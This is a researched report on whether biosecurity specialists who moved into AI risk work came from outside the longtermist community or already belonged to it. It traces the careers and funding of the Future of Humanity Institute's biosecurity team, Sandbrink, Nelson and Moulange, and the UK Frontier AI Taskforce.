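# Longtermist biosecurity researchers in AI risk work: newcomers or insiders?

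## The question, and how to tell a newcomer from an insider

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous biological events, especially deliberate or accidental releases of pathogens. In the 2020s it began to overlap with AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The overlap was in AI-enabled biological risk, the risk that AI systems help someone cause biological harm. As concern about this risk grew, people with biosecurity careers began to work on AI. Some had no earlier tie to the circle of researchers and donors who had worried about AI for years, while others already held posts or grants from that circle. The two groups are hard to tell apart, partly because "newcomer" has two meanings here.

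The term biosecurity is younger than much of the work it covers. For most of the twentieth century, defence ministries handled biological weapons, and the treaty that bans them, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force in 1975. Agricultural bodies adopted the word in the 1980s for managing risks to people, animals and plants. In 2006 the World Health Organization gave "laboratory biosecurity" a separate meaning, the control of valuable biological materials inside laboratories. *What is Biosecurity*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, recounts this history and defines biosecurity narrowly, as protection against deliberate misuse of biology, with accidents left to "biosafety". Governments often define it more broadly. The *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, for example, covers natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate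 attacks.

Longtermist biosecurity concentrates on global catastrophic biological risks. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, define these as biological events big enough to damage civilisation severely and perhaps endanger its long-term survival. An earlier definition by Schoch-Spana and colleagues, which *For the Good of the Globe* repeats, instead describes a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and the private sector together cannot contain. A health official with no interest in the far future could accept that wording, so we can infer little about people's allegiances from their use of the term.

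Effective altruism is a movement and network of organisations that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, counts tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. Its first three examples of the movement's work are preventing pandemics, providing basic medical supplies in poor countries, and "helping to create" research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values. Longtermism is the more specific view that protecting the long-run future, including from extinction, is a key moral priority. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets need not hold this view. Longtermists argue that future people count as much as present ones, that there could be enormously many of them, and that some actions today could change how their lives go.

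AI governance is research and policy work on the rules, institutions and practices that steer AI development. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) counts norms and laws as part of governance, along with formal policy. This definition is broad enough to include work by lawyers, diplomats, economists and, eventually, biologists.

### Why longtermists paired engineered pandemics with AI

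Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated both risks in *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. He put the existential risk over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war, and 1 in 6 from all causes combined. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he restated the main figures and judged that none had moved far.

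The numbers refer to existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction, but also a collapse or a dystopia from which people never recover. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported that Ord also saw an engineered pandemic and out-of-control AI as the most likely causes of extinction alone. AI and engineered pandemics rank highest among the single, identified dangers in the book's table. But Ord also gave 1 in 30 to human-made dangers that nobody has yet foreseen, according to MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a review on an online forum.

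*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview, includes Ord's explanation of how he reached these figures, starting with natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 per cent per century, the probability of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly two in a billion. Natural risk per century must therefore be very small, and Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He had worked out the mathematics of the general argument in a paper with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity researcher, and Michael Bonsall.

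Humanity's long survival does not provide the same reassurance about technologies that are only decades old. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics about 300 times higher than the risk from natural ones because a weapons programme or a cult can deliberately aim at mass death. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and they kill their hosts only to the extent that killing helps them spread. For AI, Ord multiplied two guesses, a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

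These are one philosopher's judgements, and the biological one has drawn particular criticism. Ord said each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thought even that margin surprisingly narrow. An earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), tried three rough methods. Only the first, an informal survey of people who had chosen to attend a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, gave a figure close to Ord's. Its median respondent put the chance that an engineered pandemic would end humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent. The other methods used accident rates in pathogen research and casualty records from terrorism and war, and produced far smaller numbers. The highest, for terrorism, was 1.4 in a million per year, or about 1 in 7,000 over a century, roughly 240 times smaller than Ord's estimate.

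Millett and Snyder-Beattie explained the gap by arguing that historical models leave out the main source of future danger, technology that makes advanced weapons cheaper and easier to build. They also argued that a tiny probability can justify a good deal of spending when the possible loss includes every future generation. This second argument is the longtermist one, and it does not require a figure as high as 1 in 30. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of critical essays on the movement's own forum, argues that even the low estimates lack credible support.

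Whether Ord or the critics are right matters little for tracing careers, because people with jobs and money to offer acted on the ranking, some of them well before the book appeared. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) listed risks from advanced AI and the search for a full-time biosecurity specialist as top priorities of Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, has ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics as top problems since 2016. It picks problems that are large, neglected and solvable, and estimates that preventing engineered pandemics attracts $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of what climate change receives. A longtermist institution that followed this reasoning would have employed both pandemic specialists and AI researchers years before people began asking chatbots about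 viruses.

### Two boundaries

A biologist who starts work on AI may be new to the AI safety field, new to the longtermist community, or both. A *field newcomer* is someone who had not worked on AI risk before. A *community insider* is someone who, before working on AI, held a post at an effective altruist or longtermist institution or received money from one. Someone can be both a field newcomer and a community insider, such as a pandemic researcher with five years at a longtermist institute and no publications on AI.

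Conversely, a lawyer may have written on AI liability for a decade without meeting a longtermist. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on humanity's long-term prospects, Allan Dafoe wrote mainly for longtermists but held that AI governance also deserved investment from anyone who cared about present-day policy. He observed that most economists and policy analysts come closest to seeing AI as a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, while many longtermists enter the field because they worry about superintelligence.

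Dafoe also urged longtermists to build "a metropolis" with links to computer science, social science and policymaking. He guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from things other than its direct findings, such as diverse expertise and a larger network of researchers. At least one leading longtermist thus openly aimed to recruit outsiders, so longtermist funding for someone's AI work does not prove that the person belonged to the community beforehand.

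The distinction between newcomers and insiders matters largely for assessing the claim that biosecurity experts made AI safety more diverse, because a field can gain a new discipline without gaining people from a new community.

### Three explanations, four questions

A biosecurity specialist could plausibly have come to work on AI in three ways. They may have been an outsider with no longtermist ties who moved into AI risk. They may have been an insider, already in the longtermist community, who switched from one of its priorities to another. Or they may have kept studying the same biological danger as AI became part of it.

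That last account describes the subject but not the person's community, so it can be true of an insider or an outsider. It can also be true of an organisation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes adding AI to its view of biological risk over about two years, under a definition of biosecurity that it had framed broadly enough to include new technologies. Ord gave a reason to expect this pattern. In the 2024 talk he discussed language models under pandemics as well as under AI, and said they did not change the kind of risk. He argued that biotechnology was already coming within reach of people with less skill and simpler laboratories, that language models speed this up, and that a larger pool of capable people is likelier to contain one who wants a catastrophe.

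Four questions about a person's career help to tell a newcomer from an insider, and they apply whether the person is an Oxford researcher, a think-tank president or a government adviser.

| Question | An outsider joined | An insider changed focus | AI entered the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the person train and work? | Laboratories, universities, companies or government, with no longtermist employer | At least one longtermist institution | Any employer, but one continuous biological subject |
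| Did they hold a longtermist post or grant before their AI work? | No | Yes | Either |
| When did they first publish on AI? | Around the time of a move into AI work | After earlier work on a separate biological topic | When AI tools began to affect the problem they already studied |
| Who paid for the AI work? | Any funder, including a longtermist one that recruited them | Often a longtermist funder | Often whoever paid for the earlier biological work |

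The order of events matters most, because a grant that arrives before the AI work is evidence of an existing tie, while the same grant two years later may only show that a funder liked the work. The size and directness of the tie also matter. A salaried post at a longtermist institute is a closer tie than a share of a grant to a university department with fifty staff, though both meet the definition of a community insider. Publication dates are weaker evidence, because people usually work on a subject for some time before they publish on it, and civil servants may never publish.

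Suppose a virologist named Lena Marsh trains at a public university and spends eight years in a state laboratory that tracks influenza. In 2018 a longtermist foundation gives her a two-year grant to study how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. When the grant ends, she returns to the state laboratory. In 2023 she publishes her first paper on AI, funded by the health ministry, on whether language models help novices get past that screening.

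Marsh's training and employers suggest an outsider. The 2018 grant makes her a community insider by definition, since it came five years before the AI paper, but it was short and the community stopped paying her when it ended. The AI paper's 2023 date makes her a newcomer to the field. The ministry's funding counts against the idea that longtermists moved her into AI. These answers are more useful read together than counted as votes, and they suggest that AI became relevant to a subject she already studied. She was studying who could get hold of dangerous DNA before capable language models existed, and she carried on. She is new to AI safety and has a real but weak tie to the longtermist community.

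Small changes to the story would change that reading. If the foundation had employed Marsh from 2018 to 2023 at an institute where her colleagues wrote about AI, and her paper had been about controlling superintelligent systems, the better explanation would be that she was an insider who changed focus. If the grant had not arrived until 2024, she would count as an outsider whom the community later supported.

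None of this shows what a person privately believes. Marsh may have taken the foundation's money because she shared its view of the far future, or because the state laboratory had cut her budget, and her CV would look the same either way. A person's own public statement about effective altruism or longtermism is better evidence of their beliefs than any grant. When a journalist or critic applies either label to someone, that claim needs supporting evidence.

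The other gap in the evidence is people who left no public record. Some biosecurity specialists work on classified projects, and some advise AI companies under confidentiality agreements. Others tried AI work for a few months and went back to their laboratories without publishing. Their absence probably makes longtermist ties look more common than they are. Philanthropic funders often announce their grants by name, while a ministry seldom publishes which of its scientists spent a year on AI, so longtermist ties are easier to find than most others. A specialist with no visible tie may be an outsider or may have had a funder who published nothing.

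## The Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team

Careers at the Future of Humanity Institute are a good place to start examining these questions, because the institute's staff and funders left a long public record. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. The institute lasted nineteen years, though Martin's first grant covered only three. From 2017 to 2021, its biosecurity researchers had a team of AI governance researchers as colleagues.

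The fullest history is Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg joined the staff in 2006 and warns that the account is neither unbiased nor complete. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, also covers the university's complaints. It appeared in a magazine that takes money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor.

### AI came first, then biosecurity

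In the early years Bostrom and three salaried researchers worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that sharpen memory. The institute was also developing work on global catastrophic risks. In 2008 it held a conference on the subject, and Bostrom co-edited a book about it. AI was one of several topics at the conference, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's survey figure for engineered pandemics came from this conference. The institute was therefore asking about engineered pandemics three years before it hired anyone to work on AI safety.

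The institute turned to AI almost by accident. Sandberg recalls that Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the AI chapter grew too large. It became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011, and in 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which grew into the institute's largest team.

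The Future of Humanity Institute hired specialists in biosecurity later than in AI safety. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later became a biosecurity grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was on the staff by 2014, but the first recorded senior biosecurity appointment was Piers Millett's, in August 2016. Cassidy Nelson, a doctor who had worked in public health in Australia, later co-led the team, and Gregory Lewis wrote many of its papers.

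On its web page, *Biosecurity Research Group*, the Future of Humanity Institute's team explained its purpose in longtermist terms, warning that arms races or the spread of advanced biological weapons could threaten humanity's existence. But its outside work was fairly conventional. Institute researchers had advised the US National Academy of Sciences and ran the safety and security system of iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition.

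Millett and Nelson joined an institute whose best-known book was about AI. This order of events suggests that people in AI safety knew them before chatbots became capable in biology.

### Who paid

Between 2005 and 2016, by Sandberg's figures, about 60 per cent of the institute's money came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Working at the institute in those years therefore tied a researcher fairly loosely to effective altruist money. The biosecurity team was more closely tied to it from the start. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave £88,922 to help the institute hire Millett, according to the grant notice, *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). A year later Lewis received £15,000 from Effective Altruism Grants for research on biological risk with the institute, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

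Open Philanthropy's first large grant, £1,620,452 in March 2017, shows how little the funder separated AI risk from biosecurity. It filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, but used the same write-up, also titled *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), to justify the earlier funding for Millett. Open Philanthropy praised the researchers' "values aligned with effective altruism" and said the grant also served its interest in growing that community. But it thought the institute's proficiency in machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited", and worried that the staff might miss important points or lack credibility when writing about either field. Millett was meant to fill part of that gap.

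Millett was well placed to do so because he had a degree in microbiology and a doctorate in international relations, and had served as acting head of the small United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. Open Philanthropy was paying a longtermist institute to bring in someone who had worked on the treaty. Under this report's definition, that made him a community insider in 2016, though most of his knowledge came from outside the community.

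The 2018 award was far larger. Sandberg gives it as £13.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's award notice, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists up to £13,428,434 over three years. That is nearly £4.5 million a year for an institute that had been spending about £1 million a year. This single award covered AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the institute's word for studying how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers and for recruiting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance.

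The institute received and used less than the headline figure. Open Philanthropy committed $12,250,810 outright and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. According to Sandberg, much of the grant went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had little capacity to process appointments and later stopped them.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 and 2018 grants for Open Philanthropy, had been a research fellow at the institute in 2013 and 2014, according to Timelines Wiki. Jason Matheny, later the president of RAND, was also a former member of the institute.

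At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. Sandberg describes desks in every conceivable space, research meetings with standing room only, and one tiny lunchroom. In an office that crowded, a biosecurity researcher would have had trouble avoiding conversations about AI.

### What the joint papers show

Co-authorship is stronger evidence of contact than a shared lunchroom, but it still needs careful interpretation. The team's early papers were about biology and policy. A 2017 paper proposed that laboratories doing dangerous influenza experiments should buy liability insurance or include the risk in the price of their research, according to a Future of Humanity Institute summary.

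Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied Bostrom's idea of an information hazard to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018; journal issue 2019). An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone else cause it. They argued that biologists could not handle such hazards simply by choosing between openness and secrecy. One of their cases was a supposedly new botulinum toxin, announced in 2013. Its discoverers withheld the genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against the toxin, but this also kept other laboratories from looking for a treatment. When those laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins failed.

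The paper also discusses who might misuse a given fact. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, publishing something easy to discover does little damage, since they probably know it already. But when there are many unskilled attackers, even an easily rediscovered insight can be dangerous, because many of them would never have found it alone. People now worry about language models for much the same reason, so a researcher who had worked through the argument in 2018 could apply it to chatbots without changing subject.

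Four of the five authors worked at the institute. One of them, Sandberg, had already written with Armstrong and Bostrom about confining a powerful AI. The fifth, Gigi Gronvall, worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an established American biosecurity centre. Sharing one paper does not make Gronvall a community insider, as a post or a grant might.

Direct links with the AI governance researchers appear in three later publications.

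| Publication | Number of authors | From the biosecurity side | From AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020) | 18 | Lewis, Nelson, Millett | Jade Leung, Dafoe |
| *Future Proof* (2021) | 11 | Lewis, Nelson, Millett | Leung, Markus Anderljung |
| *Differential technology development* (2022) | 5 | Jonas Sandbrink | Dafoe |

*The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) is about working out who made an engineered organism after an outbreak. Genetic engineers can reach the same result in many ways, and their training and habits affect which they choose, so their choices together form a kind of signature. The paper reported that a machine-learning model in 2018 could name the right laboratory 48 per cent of the time, and that a newer one reached 70 per cent when choosing among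 more than 1,000 laboratories. It called that "far from a smoking gun" and noted that a clever attacker might imitate somebody else's style.

Machine learning in this paper was a tool for defending against biological threats, so the paper is weak evidence that the biosecurity staff had taken up AI risk by 2020. It also had eighteen authors, including researchers outside Oxford such as Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, David Relman of Stanford, George Church of Harvard and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With so many authors, Leung and Dafoe may have contributed a great deal or only commented on a draft.

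The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Toby Ord was its first author. The author list kept by CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, includes the same three biosecurity researchers as the attribution paper, and Leung again. Sandberg says that a government minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned the report favourably in a speech. On this report, the two groups shared the aim of getting ministers to take unlikely disasters seriously, and they could pursue it without learning each other's fields.

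The 2022 paper comes closest to combining biosecurity and AI interests, because its subject, differential technology development, applies to both biotechnology and AI. Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, arguing that societies should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Because the paper has only five authors, it is also better evidence that Sandbrink and Dafoe actually worked together.

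Much of the team's policy work had no visible link to the AI side. Fifteen people signed *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, the evidence that Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues prepared for a parliamentary inquiry in 2019. Four of them gave the institute as an affiliation: Nelson, Lewis, Millett and John O'Brien. None of the AI governance researchers in the table signed. In 2020 Nelson and Lewis, both biosecurity researchers, argued in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* that Britain should prepare for accidental and deliberate threats as well as natural outbreaks.

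### The AI researchers who modelled COVID-19

Early in 2020 the biosecurity team noticed the new coronavirus and advised colleagues to get ready to work from home. Some of the institute's other researchers were soon working on the pandemic as well.

The best-known result was a study in *Science*. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much governments' measures had reduced transmission. It appeared online in December 2020 and in print the next year. Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, two of the three lead authors, belonged to Oxford's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group, as did Yarin Gal, one of the senior authors. Four of the nineteen authors gave the institute as an affiliation: Brauner, Mrinank Sharma, Joshua Monrad and Jan Kulveit.

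Some of the others had a history in AI too. John Salvatier had co-written a survey of AI experts, published in 2018, on when machines would outperform people. Vladimir Mikulik appears in a photograph of an AI safety discussion at the institute in January 2018.

The institute's closing statement lists the *Science* study under "Biological Risk", but it could be misleading to count everyone named on the study who later worked on AI as a biosecurity specialist who changed field. Brauner, for instance, co-authored a large survey of AI researchers in 2024, as did Julia Fabienne Sandkühler, who had joined the COVID-19 group for a second study. But Brauner was already working in machine learning during the pandemic, and is better described as an AI researcher who helped in an emergency and afterwards published on AI again. Kulveit, who had led the institute's COVID-19 forecasting project, stayed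 at the institute until 2023. The later work of the whole group would take more tracing, but it would not show that the machine-learning researchers among them had been biosecurity specialists.

The modelling did bring biosecurity and machine-learning researchers together. The second study, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues' *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (2021), had 24 authors, including Sandbrink, who had worked on vaccine technology and infectious disease before turning to security. Sandbrink had therefore written with machine-learning researchers a year before the paper with Dafoe.

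### The freeze and the closure

Kulveit wanted to extend the forecasting project to the whole world and warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened. According to Ough, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers.

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed the faculty meant to stifle their work. People at the university also complained, mostly that the institute ignored procedures and left others to deal with the problems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The institute had always been an odd fit for a philosophy faculty, since most of its staff were not philosophers. Sandberg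 says the rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, which must have made it harder to build a team of experienced biologists.

The AI governance team left in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

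The freeze makes the later careers harder to interpret. Contracts at the institute usually ran for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 per cent of the people hired were offered an extension. After 2020 the institute could not replace those who left. Most of its researchers would have needed another job whatever they thought about AI, so leaving Oxford is not evidence that someone had changed priorities.

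### Where the team went

Millett stayed in biosecurity. He became the founding executive director of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which NTI set up to strengthen safeguards in biological research. When NTI announced the appointment, he was still a senior research fellow at Oxford, as well as a vice-president of the iGEM foundation and a consultant to the World Health Organization. Before, during and after his time at the institute, he worked on how to let biology advance without making weapons easier to build. He was a community insider for years, but this record contains no evidence that he was an AI researcher.

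Nelson moved to a biosecurity post at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which also works on AI. The centre announced the appointment in *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. Snyder-Beattie went into biosecurity funding. Sandbrink is the only former member with a documented move into AI work. According to the European Leadership Network, he went on to study AI's effect on biological risk and to advise Google DeepMind.

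Before doing any AI work, everyone on the team held a post at a longtermist institute, and effective altruist funders paid for at least some of those posts. Any of them who later moved into AI safety therefore already had ties to the longtermist community. Their publications suggest that they kept to the same subject, since they were hired to work on biology and went on writing about who could misuse it.

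Working with AI researchers does not explain which biosecurity researchers moved into AI. Lewis, Nelson and Millett all wrote with Leung and Dafoe in 2020, yet Millett continued the same work as before. Sandbrink collaborated with AI researchers shortly before moving into AI. That timing fits equally well with colleagues drawing him towards the subject and with AI beginning to matter to anyone who studied engineered pathogens. One move is documented, and the total could be higher depending on the later careers of Lewis and O'Brien.

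## From Oxford biosecurity to British AI policy

Jonas Sandbrink came to AI through the study of infectious disease. He took a degree in medical sciences at Oxford and worked on a doctorate in the university's Nuffield Department of Medicine while at the Future of Humanity Institute. The European Leadership Network also lists fellowships at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, and consulting work for NTI. He had ties to both the older biosecurity establishment and the longtermist one.

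In 2022 AI was still one of several technologies in Sandbrink's work. *Differential technology development*, which he wrote with Hobbs, Dafoe and other colleagues (2022), discussed it alongside synthetic biology. Their model was climate policy, where governments speed up the development of clean energy to reduce the harm from dirty energy.

Sandbrink's doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), was also mainly about biology. "Dual-use" research can serve both good and harmful ends. He asked how new technology might help someone release a pandemic pathogen on purpose, and took his case studies from the search for unknown viruses in wildlife and the engineering of viruses for vaccines and gene therapy. He treated AI as another technology that could spread the same abilities. Borrowing again from climate policy, he proposed that funders count the risk of misuse against a project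 and choose the safer of two equally good projects. One of his supervisors belonged to the philosophy faculty, which housed the institute.

### Language models and biological design tools

Sandbrink became known in AI policy through a short paper, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which distinguished two kinds of AI system that people had tended to discuss together. Large language models learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. "Biological design tools", a term he introduced, learn from biological data such as protein sequences and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents.

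He argued that language models mainly affect how many people could cause harm. A chatbot can explain a technical subject to a beginner, help with planning, and suggest why an experiment failed. Design tools mainly affect how much harm an expert could cause, because they may allow designs that nobody can produce today. He worried most about the combination, because language models could eventually let people with less training use the design tools.

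Much of the argument about language models depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Historians of weapons programmes often treat it as a major barrier, and Sandbrink relied heavily on one of their books, *Barriers to Bioweapons* by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. He distinguished between kinds of tacit knowledge. A chatbot can do little to teach the muscle memory of handling laboratory equipment, but it may help more with the small adjustments that an experienced scientist could describe if asked, or with problems that normally need several specialists working together.

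Design tools raise different problems. States have often found biological weapons unattractive because the effects are hard to predict and may reach their own troops. Better design could weaken that restraint. It could also defeat screening by companies that make synthetic DNA, which compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. Sandbrink nevertheless called terrorism with a specially designed pathogen unlikely, because few people want to attempt it and the work takes skill, time and money.

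The two kinds of system need different controls. An early version of the paper recommended restricting access to the most capable language models, which only a few companies could afford to train. Sandbrink expected this to work best against less skilled people. Experts would often have legitimate access to design tools or get round the restrictions, so he looked to police and intelligence work to stop expert groups and to stronger international norms to restrain states. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would help with both kinds of AI, since anyone with a digital design still has to obtain the physical material.

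Sandbrink revised the paper repeatedly during 2023 and weakened his claims. In the abstract of the second version, he wrote that language models could already supply information that would have let past weapons programmes succeed. In the abstract of the seventh version, in December, he wrote only that they "might" remove some of the barriers those programmes had faced. He also softened the main text. In an early version, he called waiting for more evidence before acting on language models "not a viable strategy". In December he described the risks as "still largely speculative" and asked for studies comparing people using AI with people using only the internet. He noted that one experiment he cited, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour, had no such comparison group.

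In the early version's conclusion, Sandbrink wrote that biological risks were a concrete example of AI's wider dangers and "could catalyse general AI governance measures". The December conclusion omits this. A critic who suspects longtermists of using biology to win support for regulating AI could fairly quote the remark, but it was made in passing in a paper about pathogens, laboratories and screening.

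Open Philanthropy paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, and Markus Anderljung, one of the AI governance researchers who worked on *Future Proof*, commented on the manuscript. Sandbrink was already a community insider when he published on AI and biological misuse. But he had been studying deliberate pandemics all along, so it makes more sense to say that AI became relevant to his subject than that he left biosecurity for AI.

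His government work fits the same reading. His European Leadership Network profile lists him as Biological Security Advisor at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. The profile lists no post at the government's AI institute, but it is undated and may predate any such appointment.

### Cassidy Nelson and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Nelson's commitment to longtermist biosecurity is easier to document than most people's. According to the notice for one of her talks, *Cassidy Nelson* (2019), she planned to make much the same case for prevention as Millett and Snyder-Beattie. The notice presented biosecurity as a cause effective altruists should consider closely. A year later, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in *Cassidy Nelson on the twelve best ways to stop the next pandemic*. Her proposals began with diagnostic testing, vaccine platforms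 and drugs that work against many pathogens.

At the Centre for Long-Term Resilience she again worked alongside AI specialists. Its *Our Team* page lists Jess Whittlestone as head of AI policy, in an organisation of about a dozen people.

In 2023 Nelson and her colleague Sophie Rose published a report on AI and biological weapons. They explained in *Report launch* that they had divided the making of a weapon into steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and asked where AI tools might help at each one. They also sorted specialised biological tools by what they could do, how mature they were and which uses were most open to abuse. They aimed to replace general alarm about "AI and bio" with specific points where a government could intervene. They warned that without this detail people might either exaggerate the threat or miss it, and they wanted rules that would not stifle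 useful research.

Nelson had used a similar method before she worked on AI. She and Anders Sandberg had modelled biological risk as a chain of steps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) uses that model to critique the evidence that AI increases the risk. Her work was thus useful to people who doubted what many in her community had concluded.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience later gave ministers more specific advice. It recommended that the government's AI institute assess the risks of specialised biological tools, which would probably need different rules from general chatbots. Sandbrink had drawn a similar distinction.

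Rose had a more conventional public health background. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sophie Rose*, she studied human biology at Stanford and infectious disease epidemiology at Johns Hopkins, and was a research fellow at the Johns Hopkins health security centre. Like Sandbrink, she held a biosecurity fellowship with the Council on Strategic Risks. Open Philanthropy supported a fellowship there in 2023 and 2024, but it is unclear whether it paid for hers. Her earlier tie to the longtermist community is therefore less certain than Nelson's.

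The centre's own funding is less ambiguous. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists its main early donors, and Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records a later, much larger grant.

| Funder | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | More than $2.8 million | By June 2022 |
| A private foundation, not named | More than £1 million | In the 2022 annual report |
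| EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | By June 2022 |
| Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | In the 2022 annual report |
| Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching funds | August 2024 |

Open Philanthropy filed its grant under both AI risk and biosecurity. If the centre claimed all the matching money, Open Philanthropy would supply £7 million of a £10 million total. The unnamed foundation had broader interests, including poorer countries and socially responsible investment, so not all the early money came from people worried about extinction. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended the centre to donors in August 2023.

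Nelson had moved from one longtermist-funded employer to another and kept working on pandemic prevention. Like Sandbrink, she was an insider whose work expanded to include AI.

### Richard Moulange

Moulange's background was in machine learning. He took his first degrees at Cambridge and stayed for a doctorate in biomedical machine learning, which applies AI methods to medical data. His academic research was on how models perform on data unlike their training data.

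As a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Richard Moulange co-wrote a paper on the risks and benefits of open-source AI and another on governing biological design tools, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange*. He also managed research for the ERA:AI Fellowship, a training programme, according to a later profile with the same title. He then joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as its AI–Biosecurity Fellow and later became a policy manager there. Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in January 2026 and afterwards reported that Moulange had been seconded to the UK government, but did not name the department.

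He is better described as a machine-learning researcher whom the AI governance community recruited, and who specialised in the overlap between its two main concerns, than as a biosecurity researcher who moved to AI. He had no earlier biosecurity career, and his first listed work on AI policy already included biology. He does not fit neatly as a community insider either, because the fellowship that brought him into AI governance also seems to have been his first tie to the community. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he speaks of "we in the governance community" when he describes the long-standing worry about dangerous virology.

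Others have come to the same work from biology. Bhuvana Sudarshan, a bioengineer with a doctorate from London's Francis Crick Institute, did research for the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). She then joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to study how AI might contribute to biological attacks, according to GovAI's *Bhuvana Sudarshan*.

### Biosecurity inside the government's AI institute

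The British government started building its own expertise in 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team in the science ministry, cited biosecurity in its first progress report as one reason it was set up. It warned that AI systems better at modelling biology could increase the threat, and argued that companies should not be left to assess their own systems.

In June 2023 the ministry employed one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI, according to the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, so the taskforce needed help quickly. By October it had 11 partner organisations, with expertise that included biosecurity, Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. They included Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy; the research organisation RAND; and AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

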